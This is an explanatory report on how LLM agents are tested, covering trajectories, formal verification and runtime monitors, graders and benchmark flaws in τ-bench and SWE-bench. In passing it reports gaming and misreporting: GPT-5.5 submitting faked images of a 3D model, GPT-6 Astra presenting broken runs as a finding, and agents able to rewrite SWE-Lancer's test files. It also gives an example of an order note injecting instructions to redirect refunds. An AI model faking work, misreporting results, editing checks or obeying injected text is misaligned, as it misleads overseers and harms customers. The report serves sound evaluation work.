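# How AI agents built on language models are tested and assured

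## Why testing an agent differs from testing a program

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, with a task and tools to complete it. The model takes text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token according to a set of probabilities. The model can only produce text by itself, but the software around it turns some of that text into commands and carries them out, so an agent can also rebook a flight, edit a file or pay out money.

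Most of what engineers have learned from decades of testing ordinary programs still applies to the software in an agent. The language model that chooses the agent's next action is harder to test. Testers can usually check whether a program's function returned the right value, but with an agent they have to judge whether a whole course of action was acceptable, and the agent may act differently the next time it runs.

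### How an agent works

In each turn of the loop, the software assembles a context containing the instructions, the user's request and a record of everything so far. The model uses this context to write a response, which may include reasoning, a message to the user or a request to call a tool. A tool is a function with a name and parameters, such as a database lookup or a payment. If the response requests one, the software runs it and adds the result to the context, and the next turn begins. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

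The environment is whatever the tools can read or change, along with the people the agent interacts with. Memory is what the agent carries from one step or session to the next, and may be just the growing context or a separate store of notes. The scaffold, which many engineers call the harness, is the software that holds these parts together. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists its jobs as managing the execution environment, context and memory, enforcing guardrails, ordering the workflow and connecting the tools. The paper puts the harness of OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, at over 196,000 lines of code.

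A test score therefore belongs to a model and a scaffold together, and changing the scaffold can change the score even when the model stays the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, builds this point into the definitions in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a bare model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions.

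### An agent that handles refunds

Take an online shop that puts an agent in charge of refunds. The shop is invented, though its agent resembles a support example in Anthropic's guide. The agent has four tools: verify identity, look up order, issue refund, and escalate to a person. It also has a short written policy:

1. Verify the customer's identity before looking up an order or issuing a refund.
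2. Refund only an order that belongs to the verified customer and arrived within the last 30 days.
3. Take the refund amount from the order record, and refund each order at most once.
4. Escalate any refund above 100 dollars to a person.
5. Escalate unusual cases to a person as well.

A program could check rules 1 to 4. Rule 5 needs judgement, as most real policies do somewhere.

To judge what this agent does, a tester needs a record of the run. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, a mapping study of 262 papers, define a trajectory as a finite sequence of triples in time order:

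$$\tau = ((s_0, a_0, m_0), (s_1, a_1, m_1), \dots, (s_T, a_T, m_T))$$

The state $s_t$ holds the relevant facts about the agent and its surroundings at step $t$, such as the contents of memory, retrieved documents and the values in a database. The record may capture only part of it. The action $a_t$ is whatever the agent does at that step: a tool call, a message, a handover to someone else, a decision to stop. The annotation $m_t$ holds the notes that let someone reconstruct the step later, including the time, the tool and its version, and the source of each piece of data. A refund for a broken kettle might leave this trajectory:

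| Step | State | Action | Annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Request for a refund on order 5512; identity unknown | Verify identity | 10:02:11; identity tool, version 4 |
| 1 | Identity confirmed | Look up order 5512 | 10:02:14; order database |
| 2 | Order belongs to this customer; price 40 dollars; arrived six days ago; no earlier refund | Issue refund of 40 dollars | 10:02:19; amount from the order record read at step 1 |
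| 3 | Payment tool reports success | Tell the customer and stop | 10:02:23; policy, version 3 |

The last column matters because an agent can take the right action and still break a rule. Suppose the customer had typed "I paid 40 dollars" and the agent had copied the figure from the message. The action at step 2 would look exactly the same and the amount would be right, but the agent would have broken rule 3. An agent that did this would also give 90 dollars to a customer who claimed to have paid 90 for a 40-dollar kettle.

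Testers also have to distinguish the trajectory from the outcome, which Anthropic defines as the final state of the environment. An agent can tell a customer that the refund has gone through, but testers must check the payments database to know whether it has.

### Evaluation, verification, monitoring and assurance

People who check agents do four rather different things, and the words for them blur.

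Evaluation measures how well an agent performs. A team gives the refund agent a few hundred requests and counts how many it handles properly. The resulting score holds for those requests and others like them.

In the strict sense, verification means proving that a stated property holds in every case the proof covers. *Outline* (2025), a proposal for a testing standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the word more broadly, for any activity that checks a product against its specification. In August 2026, NIST was still inviting comment on these definitions for *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026). Because both senses are in use, a reader needs to find out which one a writer means by "verified agent".

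Researchers generally cannot prove much about a large language model itself, as the *Outline* concedes, but they can prove things about a plan, or about the gate between the model and its tools. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its plan in a small formal language before it uses any tool. An automated verifier then checks that every planned call meets the tool's stated conditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every possible execution obeys the policy. One of the paper's airline rules, which closely matches rule 3 above, requires the amount passed to the refund tool to derive from an earlier lookup of the reservation. If a plan could break this rule, it fails verification before any money moves.

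The model may stray from a proved plan, so He and colleagues also monitor each run as it happens. Their monitor inspects each proposed tool call just before it executes and blocks any that would break a rule. Unlike the proof, which covers runs that have not happened yet, the monitor checks only the current run.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) prove in *LeanGuard* that their gate allows a call exactly when the formal policy does. They note that the guarantee covers what gets executed, not how the model reasons, and that it is relative to a policy that people wrote and reviewed. It also assumes that every consequential call passes through the gate and that the gate reads the true state of the database. For an agent that handles a shop's refunds, such a proof could rule out a refund without an identity check, but it could not show that the agent recognises an unusual case.

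Assurance means using all this evidence to justify a claim. The claim "The agent will not refund the wrong person" might rest on a proof about the gate, test results for the identity tool and a month of monitoring logs. A structured argument of this kind is called an assurance case.

### Five assumptions that agents strain

Mirto and colleagues name five assumptions of ordinary software testing that fit agents badly.

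Much of software testing depends on repeatable results, which agents do not reliably give. A unit test, which exercises one small function, feeds in an order worth 40 dollars and checks that the total equals 40. Given the same request twice, an agent may ask the customer a question in one run and go straight to the lookup in the other, and both may be fine. Setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of tokens is, to zero does not solve the problem. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories on a set of 500 software-repair tasks, using three open-weight models and two scaffolds, with ten runs of every configuration. Scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration, and temperature zero did not reduce the variation. They attribute this to the software that serves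 the models, where rounding and the batching of requests introduce tiny differences. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then reached different solutions. A single pass or fail therefore carries little information, and it is more useful to test whether the agent passes "with sufficient probability", in the wording of *AgentAssay* (2026).

Ordinary testing also assumes that if the parts pass their tests and connect correctly, the whole system should work. But all four refund tools can pass their tests and the agent can still mix up two order numbers and refund the wrong one. Such failures are also harder to diagnose. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's research agent complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The developers could not tell whether the cause was bad queries,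 bad choice of sources or failing tools until they added tracing of full runs.

A tester also needs a complete written rule to check behaviour against, and "escalate unusual cases" is too vague to serve as one. Even a precise rule can miss what its writer wanted. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the user a better result, but failed the test as written. Whether the agent or the test was at fault depends on what the airline intended, which nobody had written down.

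The fourth assumption is a bounded environment. Testers of ordinary software replace the outside world with fixed stand-ins, such as a database that always returns the same three orders. An agent's real environment includes customers who lie, services that time out, and order notes with unexpected text. NIST warns in the *Outline* that a system that appears to work in one evaluation setting may perform differently when people and organisations interact with it in other ways.

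Finally, an agent's behaviour can change after release, whereas ordinary testing treats correctness as something to settle beforehand. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, give the example of an invented home assistant. At launch it responds to "It's too dark to read" by switching on the lights. Weeks later the supplier silently updates the model, and the assistant sometimes offers to switch them on instead, even though the developer's code has not changed. Memory can have a similar effect, because the notes an agent stores from past sessions can change how it behaves after testing.

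Concurrent and distributed programs have long given different results on different runs, and engineers of cars and medical devices have always had to deal with messy surroundings. An experienced tester might therefore object, with some justification, that nobody ever believed the simple version of these assumptions. Mirto and colleagues accept this, but think agents add or greatly worsen three problems: a range of possible actions too open-ended to list, natural-language interfaces whose meaning can change without notice, and memory that makes behaviour depend on history. Their claim seems proportionate. The old methods are somewhat less effective for agents, mainly when testers have to use evidence about the parts to judge a whole run.

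### What still works, and where

Most of the refund agent is ordinary code. The four tools, the memory store and the code that parses the model's requests behave the same way every time, so unit tests suit them. Contract tests check that two pieces of software agree on the format and meaning of what they exchange, so they suit the boundary between the scaffold and the payment service. Hazard analysis, the systematic listing of ways a step could go wrong, works well on a single dangerous call such as issuing a refund. Testers can inject faults, such as an order lookup that times out, to see whether the agent recovers. Change control applies to model versions and tool definitions as it does to code.

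Classical tests can be used even on code that handles the model's output if the tester replaces the model with canned replies, because the scaffold then runs the same way each time. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) combines this technique with recorded traces and automatic checks. Tests with canned replies do not show what the real model would have replied.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points to two older techniques for testing the model's own choices without needing one correct answer. Property-based testing checks a rule that every acceptable run must satisfy, such as "no refund exceeds the price paid". Metamorphic testing checks a relation between runs. For example, if only the customer's name changes, the refund should stay the same.

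Developers focus their tests on the predictable parts of agents, but even those parts are not thoroughly tested. Hasan and colleagues examined the tests in 39 open-source agent frameworks and 439 applications and found that over 70% of the effort went into predictable components such as tools and workflows. The model-driven planning part got under 5%, and prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. Xiong and colleagues measured ten widely used agents and found that existing tests executed, on average, 49% of all lines and 44% of the harness lines that depend on the model's output. Coverage of those model-dependent lines ranged from 5% in one agent to 93% in another. When the researchers planted artificial faults in that code, the tests caught about a third of them. They found that thorough tests of this code are hard to write because each test must first set up the data structures, running state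 and exchanges between components that the code expects. Tests from the researchers' own generator then found 122 bugs in the harnesses, 88 of them previously unknown.

Code coverage measures how many lines of a program's code its tests run. Huo and colleagues note that there is no accepted equivalent for the courses of action an agent can take. Teams therefore have no agreed standard for when they have tested an agent enough.

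### Five questions to ask of an agent

Mirto and colleagues group what a tester has to establish into five overlapping concerns, each of which amounts to a question. An agent can do well on one concern while failing another.

The behavioural concern is whether the agent's course of action is acceptable. If two customers report the same broken kettle and one gets a refund while the other waits for a person to call back, something is wrong even though neither run looks bad on its own.

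Safety tests check whether the agent stays within risk limits when something goes wrong or someone attacks it. For example, if the payment service times out, the agent might try again and send the customer 40 dollars twice. An attacker might also write an instruction in an order note to send refunds to a different card, and the agent might obey it.

The temporal concern covers both the order of steps within a run and the aging of evidence over months. An agent that pays before verifying identity breaks rule 1, even if it takes every required step. Mirto and colleagues stress the aging of evidence. If the shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, last spring's test results no longer support the claim that the agent follows the policy.

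When an agent is regulated, it matters whether an outsider can audit it. For example, a customer might complain to a regulator six months after a shop's agent refused a request. If the shop kept the refusal but did not log which version of the policy applied or what the order record contained at the time, nobody can establish whether the agent was right.

Another question is whether several agents behave acceptably together. Suppose the shop adds a second agent that compensates customers for damaged deliveries. It and the refund agent each follow their own policy faithfully, but together they pay for the same kettle twice.

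## How a task is set and a run is graded

A behavioural test gives an agent a job in a controlled copy of its surroundings and scores what happens. To test the refund agent, a tester might write the instruction "Get your money back for the broken kettle in order 5512", with a few facts about the customer. This instruction goes only to a simulated customer, usually a second language model, so the agent has to find out what the customer wants by talking to them. In tests without a customer, the agent gets the instruction directly.

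The agent works in a sandbox, a closed environment where its actions cannot affect real people or money. The tester sets up a starting state in the sandbox, here a database showing that order 5512 cost 40 dollars and arrived six days ago. The agent's usual four tools read and write this database instead of the shop's. The tester has to restore the starting state before every run. Otherwise the second run begins with the kettle already refunded, and an agent that rightly refuses to refund it again will fail the test.

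Either the customer or the agent can end the run. The software records the trajectory, and a grader, which may be a program, a model or a person, scores the finished run. Many of the problems with a test arise in grading.

### The design of τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service benchmark in which all these parts are easy to see. The models tested in the paper are long out of date, but the design is still in use. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each domain has a database, about a dozen tools and a written policy. The tools enforce some of the policy. For example, a tool returns an error if the agent tries to use a payment method that the customer doesn't have. The agent has to follow the other rules unaided, such as the limit on free bags for a silver member.

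In one of the shop tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Her instruction describes her as in debt, sad and very brief. Because the policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, the instruction also tells the simulated customer to ask how much each option would save and choose the one that saves more. This leaves only one correct ending, in which the agent processes the bottle's return, with the refund going to her credit card, and changes nothing else.

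The grader checks two things and multiplies the results:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}} \in \{0, 1\}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the one that the correct actions would produce. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information, which for Mei Davis means the strings "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that gets either part wrong scores zero.

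This only works if each task has a single correct ending, and Yao and colleagues spent most of their manual effort ensuring this. They wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the trajectory and rewrote the instruction until they could find no ambiguity. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked the ones that agents rarely or never solved. Even so, when they read 40 failed runs of their best agent, they attributed four to typos or ambiguities in the instructions.

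The simulated customer was GPT-4, set to vary its wording so that no two conversations were the same. It cost about 23 cents per task, much less than hiring people. But a model playing a customer can make mistakes that affect the agent's score. In one run, the agent recommended the wrong lamp, and the simulated customer approved it without checking its features. Yao and colleagues say that real customers do this too, and that the agent should be able to handle it. That is reasonable for a test of customer service, but part of each score then depends on chance and on how well the model plays the customer.

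The best agent, built on GPT-4o, succeeded in 61% of runs on the shop tasks and 35% on the airline tasks. The paper also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task.

### Benchmarks in use in late 2026

Several newer benchmarks keep this design and change one part of it. In τ-bench, only the agent can access the database. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, adds a telecom domain in which the customer can call tools too. This resembles technical support, where the person on the phone has to restart the router. *T1-Bench* (2026) also pairs a simulated customer with an assistant that has tools and a policy, but its tasks span several service domains and involve longer chains of searching, filtering, booking and cancelling.

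Other benchmarks have no customer and test different work. OSWorld 2.0 tests agents that operate a computer. OpenAI used it at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GDPval, Agents' Last Exam and, since November 2026, GDPx test professional work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks made with 14 specialist partners in fields such as chip design, law and biology. They argue that AI will matter far more in some fields than in others, and they criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. This is a fair point about what to measure, but it comes from the makers of a competing benchmark.

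The less these tasks are like customer service, the harder they are to grade by comparing databases, because work such as a legal memo has no single correct final state.

### What each kind of grader gets wrong

Comparing the final state with the expected one is fast, inexpensive and requires no one's judgment. But it can fail a correct run if the tester left out an acceptable outcome. Suppose the shop may refund either the original card or a gift card, and the tester recorded only the original card. An agent that asks the customer and correctly uses the gift card will fail. The comparison can also pass a run that should fail, because an agent can break a rule in a way that doesn't affect the database.

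Unit tests are the usual graders for programming tasks. If they cover too little, wrong code passes. For example, a function that calculates refunds might handle all three orders in the tests and fail on any order with a discount. Tests can also reject code that works, such as when they require a function name that the task never mentioned.

String matching checks whether the agent's answer contains required text, as τ-bench does for the sums that Mei Davis would save. When the required text is "54.04", the grader would accept the wrong answer "You will get 154.04 dollars", because it contains "54.04", and would reject the correct answer "54 dollars and 4 cents".

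For work that has no fixed answer, many testers write a rubric, a list of criteria for good work, and ask a language model to score each run against it. The model can recognise a correct answer in any wording and judge whether an agent was right to treat a case as unusual. However, it may give the same run different scores or favour certain kinds of answer. RAND, a US research institute, compared five methods of grading with a rubric, including giving the model the whole rubric at once and breaking it into separate criteria. RAND describes existing model judges as biased, fragile and out of line with experts, particularly in specialised scientific or safety-critical fields.

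A language model that reads a transcript can judge only what the transcript contains. Some testers therefore use another agent as the grader, which can open the files, run the program or query the database. This helps when the evidence is in what the tested agent produced rather than in the transcript. But the grading agent can fail in all the ways the tested agent can, and it costs more to run than a model that only reads the transcript.

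### The right refund without an identity check

Suppose that the customer in the kettle test asks for a refund on order 5512, and the agent skips the identity check:

| Step | Action | Database afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Look up order 5512 | Unchanged |
| 1 | Issue refund of 40 dollars | Order 5512 refunded, 40 dollars |
| 2 | Tell the customer and stop | Unchanged |

A final-state grader compares the database at the end of the run, $D_T$, with the expected one, $D^*$. Here, both show order 5512 refunded once for 40 dollars, so $D_T = D^*$ and the run passes. The agent did not use the identity tool, but the grader cannot detect this because the tool only reads customer records and leaves the database unchanged.

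A trajectory grader reads the steps. For the first rule of the shop's policy, it checks that the identity tool confirmed the customer in a step before each order lookup and each refund. No such step comes before the lookup at step 0, so the run fails.

The trajectory grader is right. The customer in this test happened to own the order, so nobody lost any money, but the agent would have behaved the same way with a stranger who found the order number on a discarded box.

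τ-bench has the same gap. Its shop policy requires the agent to identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode, even if the customer supplies a user ID. Looking someone up doesn't change the database, so an agent can skip this step and still score 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and give the example of an agent that processes a return without first getting the customer's explicit consent.

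One of their experiments suggests that the gap matters. When they deleted the policy from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o's score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop, but from 33.2% to 10.8% at the airline. They conclude that the shop's rules are close enough to common sense that an agent can mostly manage without reading them. The grader may also be part of the reason, because many of the airline's rules decide who may cancel and what a bag costs, and breaking those does change the database.

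A tester who wants to keep the final-state grader can add a task in which the customer is an impostor. The correct outcome is then no refund, so an agent that skips the identity check will fail. The task is also useful because it shows whether the agent acts on a failed check. But the tester has to think of a task like this for each rule, whereas a trajectory check can apply the rule to every run.

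A typical error in trajectory grading is to mark an agent down for taking a different route. If the tester records one good run and requires every other run to match it, an agent that asks a sensible extra question will fail. It's better to check rules, as property-based tests do, or to allow for several routes. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) takes the second approach in TAE-Bench, a benchmark of 191 long tasks. For each task, people draw a graph of all the evidence an agent might legitimately need. The grader then matches the recorded tool calls to the graph and gives credit for calls that obtain evidence and for preparatory calls that make this possible. The aim is to measure efficiency, so the results include the share of useful calls and the resources used, as well as accuracy. These results would not by themselves reveal a breach of policy.

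A trajectory check can't replace the outcome check either, because every step can look right while the payment system silently rejects the refund.

### Testing the judge

When a language model does the grading, a tester needs to know how often it is wrong. The usual method is to collect finished runs, have people label each one, have the model label them too, and compare. Accuracy is the share of runs on which the model agrees with the human label. It can mislead when one label is rare: if 95 runs in 100 are safe, a judge that calls everything safe is 95% accurate and useless. For this reason researchers also report the F1 score. If "unsafe" is the label to detect, then

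$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the unsafe runs that the judge caught, $FP$ its false alarms and $FN$ the unsafe runs it missed. The judge that calls everything safe has an F1 of zero.

In *AgentAuditor*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) made ASSEBench, a benchmark for judges. They ran agents built on three models through four existing safety and security benchmarks and filtered the resulting 13,587 records down to 2,293. Human experts labelled each record safe or unsafe and flagged the borderline cases. Of these records, 817 concern security (deliberate attacks from outside) and 1,476 concern safety (harm the agent causes through its own mistakes).

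Luo and colleagues also built AgentAuditor, a method for improving a judge without retraining it. First, the model reads a collection of past runs and records the setting, the risk and the agent's behaviour in each. The software then groups similar runs and picks a typical one from each group, which leaves about a tenth of the collection. The model receives the human label for each of these runs and writes out the reasoning that leads to it. When a new run arrives, the software finds the eight most similar worked examples, narrows them to three by comparing setting, risk and behaviour, and shows those three to the judge.

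Accuracy against the human labels, in percent, rose for every model they tried. Four of the ten were:

| Judge | Security, alone | Security, with AgentAuditor | Safety, alone | Safety, with AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 72.3 | 93.2 | 67.8 | 90.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.2 | 92.3 | 81.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.2 | 86.9 | 69.4 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 76.4 |

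On the security records, a single human annotator averaged 94.3%, slightly above the best judge. Luo and colleagues call the judge's performance human-level, which is about right on these records. In 2025, a tester who asked an unaided GPT-4o whether a run was secure would have got the wrong answer four times in ten, though all these models have since been superseded.

The worked examples matter more than the instruction to reason. In a separate test on R-Judge, an older set of labelled runs, Gemini alone was 81.2% accurate. Prompting it to reason step by step lowered this to 77.8%, because it began to consider unlikely risks and raised more false alarms. With reasoning and three randomly chosen examples, it reached 82.8%, and with the full method it reached 96.1%.

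There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. The examples came from the same dataset as the runs being judged, although Luo and colleagues did not score the examples themselves. The gains also shrink when the labels contain errors. A shop that wanted similar accuracy would probably have to label many of its own refund runs accurately first.

The other reason is that the human labels depend on the standard chosen. Luo and colleagues relabelled the borderline safety records twice, once strictly and once leniently. Without AgentAuditor, Gemini was 68.0% accurate by the strict labels and 82.6% by the lenient ones, while Claude was 83.5% accurate by the strict labels and 74.1% by the lenient ones. Saying that a judge is "83% accurate" therefore means little unless we know which standard the labellers used. With examples labelled to the relevant standard, Gemini scored about 91% on both.

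Even 93% accuracy may be too low for some uses. If 10 of 1,000 refund runs are unsafe, a judge that is right 93% of the time on both safe and unsafe runs will flag about nine of the unsafe runs and about 69 safe ones. A person could review those 78 runs, so the judge is useful as a filter, but using its count to estimate the rate of unsafe behaviour would overstate that rate nearly eightfold.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, from 3D modelling to data analysis, which took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, published results for new models and a test of whether AI graders could replace the reviewers. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article,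 reports that AI graders calibrated on older models overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Claude Opus 4.8 by about two and a half, though they ranked the models in roughly the right order.

The center's explanation is that judging such work is itself hard for an agent. The grader has to open each file in the right professional software, operate that software and look at the result as a paying client would. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model, and a grader could discover this only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry.

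An agent that grades badly, getting the overall rate wrong, can still be a helpful critic, because a critic only has to find some real faults. For the same round of tests, the center added a second agent to the scaffold. This agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The center thinks this helped turn extra spending into better work.

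### Hand-grading at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried the expensive alternative of having its staff grade agents on tasks from the group's own work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

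For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders judged agents' work by the criteria they would apply to an employee. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the criteria, and 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over to the agent. The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this is still failure, because Epoch would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision. τ-bench, which gives no partial credit, would have recorded zeros. Partial credit shows how far off an agent is, but it is easy to misread as the share of the job the agent can do.

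In one failure that the hand-graders caught, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and the report existed would have missed this. In general, the tested models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic, it produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style to follow, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

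In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on those two newer models and four others, again on real Epoch tasks. None of the six met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.2's score as 174, a record at the time.

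The October results need some discounting because the round had only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each, and one unusually good or bad result can shift the average by several points. They also reflect only one organisation's standard. No run passed, partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. Hong and colleagues had already removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Still, a company that looked only at the index would not have known that the two models leading it fell short of an employee's standard at this kind of work. The company could have had its staff grade their work on a few tasks to find out whether the models met its own standard.

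## When a high score does not show the ability

Someone who reads a benchmark score usually wants to know whether the agent has some ability, such as handling refunds properly. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, break the inference from score to ability into two links:

$$\text{agent has the ability} \iff \text{agent does the task} \iff \text{grader reports success}$$

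Task validity means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task.

Each link can fail in either direction. If the shop's tester leaves the answers in a folder that the agent can open, the agent can copy them and make the right refund without knowing how to handle refunds, so the test lacks task validity. The test also lacks task validity if the order lookup is broken, because even a good agent can't finish. It lacks outcome validity if the grader passes an agent that refunded the wrong order, or fails one that correctly used a gift card, as in the earlier example.

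### Ten benchmarks against a checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. The checklist covers practical matters, such as whether the tester clears old data between tasks, whether the agent can reach the answers, and whether anyone has measured how accurate a model judge is. In July 2025 they published the results of applying it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting of results.

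Their best-known example is τ-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the agent should leave the database unchanged. An agent that returned only empty replies therefore scored 38%, beating the GPT-4o agent's 35%. Such an agent would also pass the impostor test suggested earlier for the refund agent, because it would never pay anyone.

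In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, agents could write to the benchmark's own test files, so they could score 100% without doing any of the jobs. KernelBench tests code for graphics processors on random numbers, but it never varied the shape of the inputs, and it overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. OSWorld understated one agent's score in its web browser section by 28 points, because websites had changed since its release and broken 13 of the section's 46 tasks.

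These findings describe the benchmarks as they stood in 2025, and some have since been repaired. Zhu and colleagues fixed CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web software, and removed an overestimate of 33 points. For τ-bench, *SABER* (2025) introduced a corrected version that resolves contradictory booking policies and unclear requests, such as an instruction to pay with "the credit card" when the customer has several. A Princeton University leaderboard, in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, carries a warning about known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and offers a cleaned set of the other 26. In March 2026 the maintainers released τ³-bench with corrected tasks, and they now mark the original release by Yao and colleagues as outdated.

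*Veritas* (November 2026) found that an agent that takes no action still gets full marks on 23 tasks in τ²-bench. On those tasks, the grader checks only that the database is unchanged, because the agent's messages don't have to contain anything in particular.

Low scores can also mislead. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failed runs on five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0%). WebArena, which tests agents on websites, rejected acceptable behaviour in 21.7% of its audited failures. WorkArena had no wrong verdicts among its 24 audited failures, so careful checks of the final state can work well.

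### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from resolved issues, mostly bug reports, in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader runs hidden tests to check whether the agent fixed the problem without breaking anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair. The score on this set, called SWE-bench Verified, became a standard number to quote when launching a model.

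In February 2026 OpenAI stopped quoting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, raising the question of whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. An audit covered the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they raised.

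They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the code that the task never specified. For example, one task is to make a tool show Python's type hints in its diagrams, and the tests fail any solution without a function named `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard, and OpenAI did not audit the rest. That share is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. Still, if nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%, barely above the best model's existing score.

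OpenAI's other reason was training-data contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the test tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

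To see how far this went, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, reference fix and tests for each task and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much they revealed, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answer in the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Gemini did this for one task when given only the task's ID.

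This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the solutions, but OpenAI did not estimate how much this raised their scores. Contamination and faulty tests also make each other worse. When a test requires a name that the task never mentions, a model that has memorized the fix will pass, but one that works it out will probably fail.

### SWE-bench Pro and its repairs

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, took the tasks from projects under copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions of the code to share them on the same terms. It expected that AI developers would be less likely to train on such code. The best score on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

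The new benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, had many of the old faults. Soon after OpenAI recommended it, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI then published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. A separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

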